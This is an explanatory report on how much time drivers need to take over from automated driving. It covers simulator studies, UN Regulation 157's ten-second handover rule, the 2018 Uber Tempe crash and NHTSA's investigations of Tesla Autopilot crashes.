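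Even this understates the problem, because a driver who misses a request does not take over after 7 seconds. In the simulator, the car braked automatically if nobody responded. More time helps slow drivers, but a driver who never notices the request needs a better signal or a car that can stop safely on its own.

### Simulators, expectation and practice

People in these experiments know that a request to take over is coming. In the Delft experiment, a request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took over, and this happened nine times in one session. The owner of an automated car might ride for weeks without one. Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the meta-analysis, list this awareness among its limits in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020). They also note that the meta-analysis compares different studies and so cannot prove what causes a slow takeover.

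People respond faster after their first takeover, so an average over nine takeovers will be shorter than the time for the first, which is the only one that many owners may experience in a year. The Delft researchers gave everyone ten minutes of practice and varied the order of the situations. Varying the order stops practice from favouring one situation over another, but the results do not show how an unpractised driver would respond.

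Long, dull journeys probably slow people further. Feldhütter and colleagues found that tired drivers given 5 seconds to take over braked harder, chose worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing than alert ones. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the smell of peppermint could prepare drowsy drivers for the sound of a takeover request. To make people drowsy, they had them sit through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving before each request.

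Technical problems left only 33 usable takeovers by 18 people, too few to show whether the smell helped. The delay before people notice a smell is also a practical obstacle. In a pilot test, people noticed it about 3 seconds after the spray, which is a large part of the time when a driver has only 7 seconds to take over. In the main experiment, when the researchers released the smell 3 seconds before the sound, only two of eight drivers remembered smelling it.

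Simulators can also make drivers slower to take over than they would be on the road, because drivers know that a crash is harmless. They may finish a sentence before taking the wheel, even in a very realistic simulator like the one in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), which places the complete cockpit of a production car inside a curved screen.

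Data from real cars show faster responses. Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected reports of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure in the meta-analysis. However, the people in the manufacturers' cars were probably watching the road, whereas many participants in the simulator studies were looking at something else, so these data don't show that ordinary owners need only a second.

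### Asking for a decision instead of a takeover

If the situation is not dangerous, a car can ask the person to make a decision while it keeps driving. *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation* (Muslim, Abe and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of doing this in a simulator at the University of Tsukuba. Forty people aged 22 to 69 rode at 60 km/h until their car reached a traffic jam moving at 20 km/h. The next lane was flowing freely, but the car could safely stay behind the jam, so nobody had to take over.

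| Design | What the car does | What the 40 drivers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slows down and stays in its lane | 36 took over, and 34 of them changed lanes |
| 2 | Also advises the driver to take over and change lanes | 37 took over and changed lanes |
| 3 | Offers to change lanes, and does so if the driver presses a button within 6 seconds | 36 accepted, 2 changed lanes themselves and 2 did nothing |
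| 4 | Changes lanes after 6 seconds unless the driver presses a button | 25 let it continue and 15 stopped it |

The fourth design gave the driver a 6-second countdown in which to correct the machine before it acted. As in every design, a display first showed the traffic jam, here 4 seconds before the countdown began, so an attentive driver had 10 seconds in all. Drivers still trusted this design the least. They said 6 seconds was very short for deciding whether to stop the manoeuvre while faster cars were passing.

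Drivers also checked the traffic less carefully when the car did the steering. Everyone who changed lanes by hand looked in the right-hand mirror for at least 2 seconds first. With the third design, 11 drivers pressed the button without looking, and with the fourth, six did not look before letting the car change lanes. The automatic lane changes passed closer to other cars, at about half a second compared with roughly one second for the manual ones.

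In the fourth design, doing nothing counts as agreeing to the manoeuvre, so a sleeping driver gives the same response as one who has looked and approved. The third design avoids this because the car stays behind the jam if nobody responds, but pressing the button does not show that the driver looked first.

The experiment involved no emergency, and the researchers had told the drivers to watch the display, so it cannot show how people absorbed in a film would use 6 seconds. A car that is about to reach its limits cannot use the third design, because it has no safe default while it waits for an answer.

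### Takeovers without a request

With the first design, 36 of the 40 drivers took over although the car had not asked them to. This is normal in cars with Level 2 automation, which steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. Drivers take over when they dislike what the car is doing, so researchers have no signal from which to measure a takeover time.

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied such takeovers on real roads. They collected 16,446 recordings from 364 drivers, each covering the 10 seconds before and after the automation switched off. They then removed planned manoeuvres, such as turns and stops at red lights, which left 6,206 takeovers to analyse.

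In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted while the automation was still on. The automation usually switched off almost immediately afterward, with a median delay of 0.08 seconds, because pressing the brake often turns it off.

The danger often continued to grow after the driver took control. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell to a lower point in the next five seconds than in the previous five. Among takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. The median time until the danger had passed was 2.1 seconds, and about a quarter of cases took more than five.

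Time to collision can fall even when the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. If the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed, the time to collision starts to rise only when the driver brakes harder than c²/s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. For a car 30 metres behind and closing at 10 m/s, this is 3.3 m/s², but half as much, 1.7 m/s², is enough to avoid the collision. A driver who brakes at 2.5 m/s² will therefore stop closing in time, although the time to collision falls at first.

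Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found that in 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 40% of these, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover. In about 30%, a vehicle plainly visible on the video was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late or did not match it. The recordings do not show which part of the car was at fault.

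Drivers seem to step in when the car brakes later than a person would. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to calculate how a person would have handled the seconds before. The further the car departed from that calculated behavior by closing in too fast, the more likely the driver was to take over in the next quarter of a second. But the model improved their predictions only slightly, so it explains a small part of why people intervene.

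These drivers were supposed to be watching the road, so they had an advantage over a Level 3 user who is reading. The recordings came from people who had installed special equipment in their cars. Many were volunteers who may know the technology unusually well. Because each recording begins with a takeover, the collection cannot show how often drivers failed to take over when they should have.

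## The ten-second handover rule for automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car may begin to stop by itself. It covers automated lane keeping systems, Level 3 systems that do all the driving in a motorway lane. According to the UN treaty record, it came into force on 22 January 2021. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, which mostly limited use to traffic jams. The amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

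### From the request to a standstill

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the driver does not respond, the car goes through four steps:

1. It shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, with a sound, a vibration or both. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops.
2. Within four seconds, the warning becomes more insistent and, if the car is moving, includes a vibration.
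3. After ten seconds at the earliest, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².
4. Once the car is stationary, the system switches off. The driver cannot use it again until the next engine start.

The driver can still take over during the stop. Braking at 4 m/s² takes about 4 seconds from 60 km/h and 9 seconds from 130 km/h, so including the ten-second handover period, an unresponsive driver has 14 to 19 seconds to take over.

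For an event known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the handover request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. For roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a truck, the request must come as soon as the car detects the problem. But after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or of a main control unit, the car may begin to stop at once, so the driver is not guaranteed ten seconds.

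The car must also check that someone is able to take over. It issues a request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also have detected at least two kinds of sign that the driver is awake, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. If it has not, it warns the driver and issues the request within another 15 seconds.

A driver who falls asleep could travel for 55 seconds before the car begins to stop: 30 seconds without signs of wakefulness, 15 seconds of warning and the ten-second wait. At 130 km/h, that is about 2 kilometres.

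### What counts as taking over

A driver can end automated driving with a dedicated switch, which must guard against accidental use, for instance by requiring a double press. Holding the wheel and turning it firmly enough also ends it. Braking or accelerating ends it only if the driver is holding the wheel. A driver who brakes with no hands on the wheel can slow the car further, but the system keeps steering and issues a takeover request.

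After a request, the driver has an easier way to take over. The system may switch off once the driver has taken hold of the wheel and appears attentive. Looking at the road ahead, looking in the mirrors or turning the head towards the driving task is enough to count as attentive.

A driver can meet this test before being ready to act. Judging by Gold and colleagues' experiments with a 7-second time budget, drivers have their hands on the wheel about a second before their first deliberate input. A system that switched off as soon as it was allowed to could therefore do so before the average driver had done anything more than hold the wheel.

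### The car keeps driving while it waits

Throughout the ten seconds, the car must continue to steer, keep its distance and avoid collisions. It may slow down, but it normally is not allowed to stop unless something blocks its path.

This requirement matters because the car's sensors often cannot detect what is ten seconds ahead. The table compares the shortest forward sensing range the regulation allows with the distances a car covers if it holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s².

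| Speed | Distance covered in ten seconds | Distance to standstill if nobody takes over | Minimum sensing range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 201 m | 46 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 374 m | 90 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 524 m | 150 m |

At 130 km/h, a car with the minimum sensing range detects a stationary obstacle about 4 seconds before reaching it, so it cannot give the driver ten seconds to respond. The regulation therefore requires the car to be able to stop for a blocked lane without the driver's help. The sensing ranges assume braking at 5 m/s², which leaves the car about half a second to react at 130 km/h and about one second at 60 km/h.

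Suppose the system sounded an alarm and immediately switched off. A car 1.8 metres wide, in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, enters a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres at 100 km/h. If it carries straight on, it crosses the lane marking after about 1.5 seconds. A driver who needed the meta-analysis's average of 2.72 seconds to take over would be too late, even on an empty road.

Under Regulation 157, if the driver responds too slowly to a handover request, the car makes an unwanted stop, so the driver is not the only safeguard during the handover. Level 2 assistance falls under a separate UN rule, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, and leaves the driver responsible throughout.

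When automated lane keeping ends, the regulation also forbids the car from switching to simpler assistance that continues to steer or control the speed, which the driver could mistake for full automation. Automatic emergency braking stays on.

### The emergency manoeuvre

When a crash is imminent, the car acts without waiting for the driver. The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as a situation in which braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent a crash. The car must then brake, at full force if necessary, and may also swerve. It may leave its lane only if its sensors cover the front, side and rear and the swerve is at least as safe as braking.

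For a stationary obstacle, the car reaches this threshold 1.7 seconds before impact at 60 km/h and 3.6 seconds before impact at 130 km/h. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it can still avoid the obstacle by braking 1.0 and 2.3 seconds before impact, respectively. The emergency manoeuvre therefore starts well before the physical limit, and the regulation calls for the car to anticipate danger and slow down even earlier. Intervening late avoids interrupting a driver who may be about to act, but there is no such driver here. The traffic behind is still a reason not to brake hard too soon.

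When the danger has passed, the system resumes normal driving. Unlike the minimal-risk stop, the emergency manoeuvre does not end automated driving or require the person to do anything.

The driver may be unable to stop a false emergency manoeuvre. Under the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system "at any time", but a later clause allows the system to delay switching off until the imminent risk has disappeared. If a faulty sensor registers an obstacle that isn't there, the system may treat the risk as ongoing and keep braking. UN Regulation 152, by contrast, requires a way for drivers to interrupt automatic emergency braking.

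### Which crashes the car must prevent

The car must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide what is preventable, engineers can simulate a competent and careful human driver in the same situation. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the car must avoid it too.

The simulations cover three events: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lanes and reveals an obstacle, and the car ahead brakes suddenly. The regulation offers two driver models as guidance. In one, the driver reacts to danger by braking hard, and in the other, the driver anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it.

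| | Driver who reacts | Driver who anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s | no separate allowance |
| Time from then until braking starts | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Build-up of braking | 0.6 s | about 0.5 s |
| Strongest braking | 7.6 m/s² (0.774 g) | 6 m/s² |
| Least time needed to lose 10 m/s of closing speed without a collision | 2.1 s | 1.8 s |

The last row follows from the figures above it. At 10 m/s, the reacting driver closes the gap by 11.5 metres in the 1.15 seconds before the brakes begin to work, and by another 9.5 metres while braking. The anticipating driver has weaker brakes but starts sooner, and in practice may already have slowed gently.

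In a cut-in, the reacting driver's 0.4 seconds begin when the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, because cars normally wander that far. The regulation also sets a direct requirement for cut-ins by slower cars. The automated car must avoid a collision if

T > c/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where c is the closing speed in m/s and T is the time to collision, in seconds, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, T is about 1.2 seconds, so the car has about 1.9 seconds from the first visible movement. This is slightly less than the reacting driver needs, although the two measurements start from slightly different points.

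The comparison sets a minimum, and the regulation expects automated cars to avoid some crashes that the model driver could not. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) shows that whether a crash counts as preventable depends on how engineers describe the event in numbers, which driver model they use and how they judge its performance. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes replacing the yes-or-no answer with a probability of collision, estimated from many simulated runs.

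The regulation compares the machine with a driver who starts braking 1.15 seconds after the first sign of danger, but it gives the person in the seat ten seconds to take over.

### Where ten seconds came from and whether it is enough

The clause that sets the ten seconds gives no reason for the number. Governments and industry worked on the text together. The document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* shows that in January 2019 Germany circulated consolidated drafts and the trade associations OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and their suppliers, contributed their own proposals.

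Ten seconds is longer than most takeover experiments allow. In the earlier calculation for older drivers who were reading, only about 1% needed more than ten seconds to make their first input.

One can still object that Level 3 rules give too little thought to takeover time. The minimum wait is the same for every driver, whether the car is doing 30 km/h in a queue or 130 km/h in heavy traffic. It also accounts for when people respond, but not for how well they understand the traffic or drive afterwards.

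The legal side of the objection concerns when responsibility passes from the system to the driver. Mercedes accepted full responsibility for accidents while its Level 3 system was driving, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If the car crashes a second after the driver grasps the wheel and the system switches off, a court may have to decide whether the driver had really taken over. The regulation requires a recorder that stores the order of events, but its time stamps need only be accurate to within one second, so it could be unclear whether the driver had half a second or two seconds.

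Drivers who are slow to respond do not have to take over within ten seconds to prevent a crash, because the car continues to drive, then stops, and they can step in at any point. This works well at low speeds, where a stop in a queue is a nuisance, but a car that stops in a fast motorway lane creates a new danger. The amended regulation therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder. The car may still stop in its lane if changing lanes would be riskier.

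The ten-second rule does not help a driver who responds quickly but badly, because the car stops driving itself once the driver responds. Extending the ten seconds to fifteen would make no difference to someone who grabs the wheel after two. It would be better if the automation kept steering and braking until the driver had watched the road for a few seconds or used the controls appropriately.

### Newer rules and fewer cars

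The 2022 amendments raised the speed limit and allowed lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). Until September 2027, countries that apply the regulation must accept approvals issued before September 2023.

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first two global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One is a global technical regulation, which twelve parties, including the EU, the United States, China and Japan, voted for on 24 June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The other, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

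The new rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* explains that a manufacturer must instead present a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, and monitor its cars in service. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes a distinction between features that need a person to take over and those that do not. If a feature needs a person, the car must check that the person is ready before handing over control, and must bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds.

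Working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) deal with some of the weaknesses in takeover research. For the accompanying guidance, the European Commission proposes including likely users in tests, not only engineers, and encouraging manufacturers to justify the number of participants. The working group left transitions from automated driving to driver assistance for later.

China's new standard, described by GlobalAutoRegs, also requires a Level 3 car to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the user does not take over. The standard applies to new models from July 2027 and to all models a year later.

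Carmakers are withdrawing the cars the ten-second rule was written for. Germany approved Mercedes' Drive Pilot at the end of 2021, but neither the S-Class introduced in January 2026 nor the revised EQS offers it. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW has left its Level 3 system out of the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand, though development continues. *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Stellantis has shelved a system it announced in 2025 and never sold. The same article cites an analysis that blames high costs, narrow operating conditions and infrequent use.

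Mercedes now offers a Level 2 system that also works on city streets and handles junctions and traffic lights. Drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and they remain responsible for what the car does. They can use automation in many more places, but they are no longer guaranteed ten seconds to take over.

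## Crashes in which the person had a second or less

In 2018 an alert in an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit and killed a pedestrian. In 16 collisions between Teslas and emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, on average.

### The Tempe crash second by second

Uber was developing software to drive a modified Volvo XC90 along mapped routes. The software did all the driving, and an employee behind the wheel had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car was approaching a woman at about 45 mph (72 km/h) as she pushed a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk.

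The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | The laser sensor detects an "unknown object", which the software treats as stationary |
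| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | The software classifies her as a bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | "Unknown object" again, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | "Bicycle" again, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
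| about 1 s | | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator turns the wheel, which switches the automation off |
| 0.7 s after impact | 37 mph | The operator brakes |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software didn't correctly predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily across the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

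### Why Uber added a one-second delay

Uber called the delay "action suppression". It began when the car could avoid a crash only by braking harder than 7 m/s², or by building up its braking faster than 5 m/s³ (5 m/s² of extra deceleration each second). During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over.

Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents before the Tempe crash. The NTSB does not say whether unneeded braking caused any of them.

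When the second was up, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if this would still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. But the delay began only when braking within those limits could not prevent the crash. A second later, that would almost always still be true unless the other road user had moved out of the way, so the car would not brake hard in most real emergencies.

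Uber's software thus ruled out hard braking in the only situation in which Japan's 2002 guideline allowed it. The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be technically reasonable in a system under development. It objected mainly to combining the delay with a rule against hard braking when braking could only soften the impact.

### What faster braking could have achieved

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. A rough calculation shows what would have happened if it had started braking at once:

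- Within the software's limits, the car would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph, because the brakes would have needed well over a second to build up to 7 m/s².
- With the faster build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.
- With the car's full braking of about 9 m/s², applied instantly, it would have stopped in about 21 metres, just short of her.

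Removing the delay alone would therefore have cut the impact speed by less than 10 mph. The late recognition and the limits on braking mattered more. The calculation assumes the woman would still have been in the car's path, but a slower car would have given her more time to get clear.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the woman's movement, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The system started braking only 0.2 seconds before the point when Uber's software recognised the emergency, but it did not delay or limit its braking. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

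Uber had set up the car to switch off Volvo's braking and collision warning whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies said that the radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

### Why the operator could not make up for the delay

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculates that the operator could have stopped it in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. This estimate is cautious because it subtracts the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time to impact, although a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at full speed. The car was 74 metres away when it left the bend and needed about 22 metres to stop, so the operator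 could have waited about 2.6 seconds before braking.

But she was looking down from 6 seconds before impact until about 1 second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show at the bottom of the centre console, where she had looked 23 times in the last three minutes.

Only an inattentive operator would have needed the extra second, and that operator had no way of knowing it had begun. Even an alert at the start of the delay would probably have come too late to prevent the crash. If the operator had braked at full force 0.6 seconds after the alert, as quickly as the young drivers in the Japanese simulator who expected an obstacle, the car would still have hit the woman at about 27 mph.

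Uber could have foreseen the inattention. It rarely reviewed videos of its operators, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail, so an operator's attention is likely to fade as the software improves. The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment as contributing factors.

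According to Streetsblog SF (2019), an Uber spokeswoman said the company regretted the death and had adopted "critical program improvements". Streetsblog USA reported that Uber also acknowledged underestimating how difficult the operators' job was. When it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car, used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and left Volvo's braking on. It also removed the delay and let the software brake hard to soften a crash. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a later version of the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time.

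Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed the delay, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, braking at 7 m/s² can start as late as 0.8 seconds before impact, compared with 1.4 seconds at 45 mph, so the software has longer to confirm that a hazard is real. The result therefore does not show that the delay was unnecessary at the speed the car was travelling in Tempe.

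### Autopilot and stopped emergency vehicles

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating why Teslas using it kept hitting emergency vehicles that had stopped at the scene of an earlier crash. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analyses 16 collisions with stopped emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, all on motorway-type roads.

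On average, Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact". A car travelling at 65 mph that can brake at 8 m/s² must start braking 1.8 seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle, so a driver who waited for Autopilot to abort control could not brake in time to avoid the collision.

The drivers could have seen the danger much earlier. In the cases with video, the scene came into view an average of 8 seconds before impact. In most of the 16 cases, the collision warning sounded immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. In the 11 cases with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact.

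All 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel. Autopilot checked drivers' attention mainly by detecting their hands, and it had alerted only two of them to pay attention in the five minutes before the crash. Four had received no such alert since they last switched it on. NHTSA concluded that drivers could comply with the system's checks and still not be ready to act.

The investigation grew to cover 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of these were fatal. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes.

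| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 s | 8 | 7% |

For 135 crashes, NHTSA could also tell how the driver responded. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78%. Most of these drivers had time to avoid the crash but did not use it.

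NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on drivers with a system that drivers could use in many conditions. Autopilot also discouraged drivers from helping to steer. It resisted their corrections and turned off its steering if they pushed harder, whereas the rival systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed by themselves.

### The recall and the position in 2026

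In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot, to update their software. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards*, the update made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used the steering function off motorways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall.

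The recall tried to keep drivers attentive enough that they would not need a minimum time to take over, and it did not give them one. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the changes were adequate. By then at least 20 cars with the new software had crashed, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). When NHTSA's testers covered the camera inside the car, they found no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software.

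By January 2026, about 99% of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether the update works. NHTSA has apparently not announced a result of its inquiry.

In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) stepped up a newer investigation, which covers about 3.2 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that also requires supervision. Strong reports in *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes* that NHTSA wants to know whether the system can alert drivers "with sufficient time to respond". The agency is concerned that the system fails to detect when glare, fog or something similar has degraded the cameras' view, and so does not warn the driver properly. The opening document lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

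NHTSA has been less worried by the opposite error, unexpected braking. In July 2026 it closed its investigation of the problem in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### Which failures a longer time budget would have prevented

In these crashes, the system failed in one of three ways: it waited by design, it did not detect the hazard in time, or it handed back control at the last moment. Allowing the driver more time to act helps only if the system can detect that the driver is needed.

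Uber's built-in delay used up one of the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Removing it would have helped the brakes more than the operator, because 1.2 seconds is less than half the average takeover time in experiments. To give her a useful warning, the software would have had to alert her before it had settled on a classification. It had changed its classification several times by 2.7 seconds before impact, and an alert at that point could have let a quick operator stop the car. Such early alerts would also have caused many more false alarms, since software under development often can't classify what it detects with confidence.

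Requiring the software to give the operator a minimum time to take over would not have helped in Tempe while the software predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's path, because it would not have asked the operator to take over at all. The same applies to Autopilot if it did not detect the stopped vehicles until just before the crash. If it had asked for help as soon as the hazard came into view, more than half of the drivers in NHTSA's table would have had at least 5 seconds to act, but a car that could recognise the hazard that early could also have braked for it.

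Some hazards appear too late for a takeover request. *The mock civil trial for a hypothetical crash* (Kitazaki, Akamatsu and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 crash on Japan's Tomei Expressway. A Tesla was driving with Autopilot on when the car ahead changed lanes to avoid the scene of an earlier collision. The Tesla accelerated into the people and vehicles there, killing a motorcyclist. The court convicted the driver but did not rule on whether Autopilot was defective, because it was unclear whether the system had malfunctioned or had reached the limits of what it could detect.

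Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, compare the time available in a crash with the time the driver needs to notice, act and stop. They had usable data on ten rear-end crashes involving cars with some automation. They judged that the drivers in seven of these could not have prevented the crash, because doing so would have required braking at more than 0.7 g. In the other three, the drivers needed to brake harder than they did. The Volvo in Tempe could brake at 0.92 g, so the 0.7 g limit is rather low and a few of the seven crashes may have been avoidable.

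A time budget would have helped most in crashes where the automation was still working and could have kept running. In 111 of the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the driver seems to have accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering by turning the wheel, while the speed control stayed on. The car then drifted out of its lane. In 43 of the 55 cases NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than 5 seconds later.

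If Autopilot had kept steering until the driver clearly had control, many of these drivers would have had time to notice. But a driver who turns the wheel to avoid something needs the car to respond at once. Pausing the automatic steering and then resuming it, as the rival systems do, protects against accidental switch-offs without resisting the driver's steering.

More time could also help when cameras are degraded, because fog or low sun often impairs them before there is anything to hit. If the car detected the problem early, it could keep driving more slowly while the driver took over. In the crashes with stopped emergency vehicles, however, Autopilot disengaged when the collision was already imminent, and it could not have given drivers more time without detecting the obstacle sooner.

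### What crash reports can show

Crash reports leave out the drivers who took over in time. If drivers avoided 9,999 of every 10,000 stopped vehicles that Autopilot missed, NHTSA's files would still contain only the one they hit. The files can show that drivers failed to use several seconds of warning, but not how often this happens. The tally of F-16 saves has the opposite bias, because it leaves out the failures.

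The files also don't contain every crash. According to NHTSA, Tesla mostly receives data automatically only when a crash sets off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that American police record. Tesla's published crash rates usually count only crashes that set off such a device. In 2026 NHTSA was concerned that Tesla might be under-reporting crashes in poor visibility, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

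Futurism was right that a last-second switch-off is a reason to distrust reports that Autopilot was off at the time of a crash. In Tempe, the software had been driving for 19 minutes when the operator turned the wheel, which switched off the automation 0.02 seconds before impact. A record of who was in control at impact would list the operator.

A driver who brakes or wrenches the wheel in the last second before a crash turns Autopilot off, as in many of the everyday takeovers that Wang and Zhou studied, and an emergency intervention by the car may do so too. A late switch-off therefore does not show that the automation caused the crash by switching off, let alone that Tesla meant to shift the blame. NHTSA gives only an average for the 16 crashes and does not say what triggered each switch-off. To tell whether the switch-off was a cause or an effect, investigators would need to know the order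 of the driver's inputs, the emergency braking and the switch-off in each crash.

The times for which hazards were visible may also be overstated, because reviewers watching a video of a crash know there is a hazard to find and may spot a distant vehicle sooner than an attentive driver would. This could shift some crashes into an adjacent row of NHTSA's table, but it is unlikely to explain the 19 cases in which the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more.

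Early reports can wrongly blame the automation. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a woman's home and killed her. People first suspected its self-driving software, but federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press article *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

Outsiders often cannot check such claims. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three deadly crashes in which federal filings list one of Tesla's systems as engaged. The public versions are redacted, which limits what readers can learn about the automation's role.
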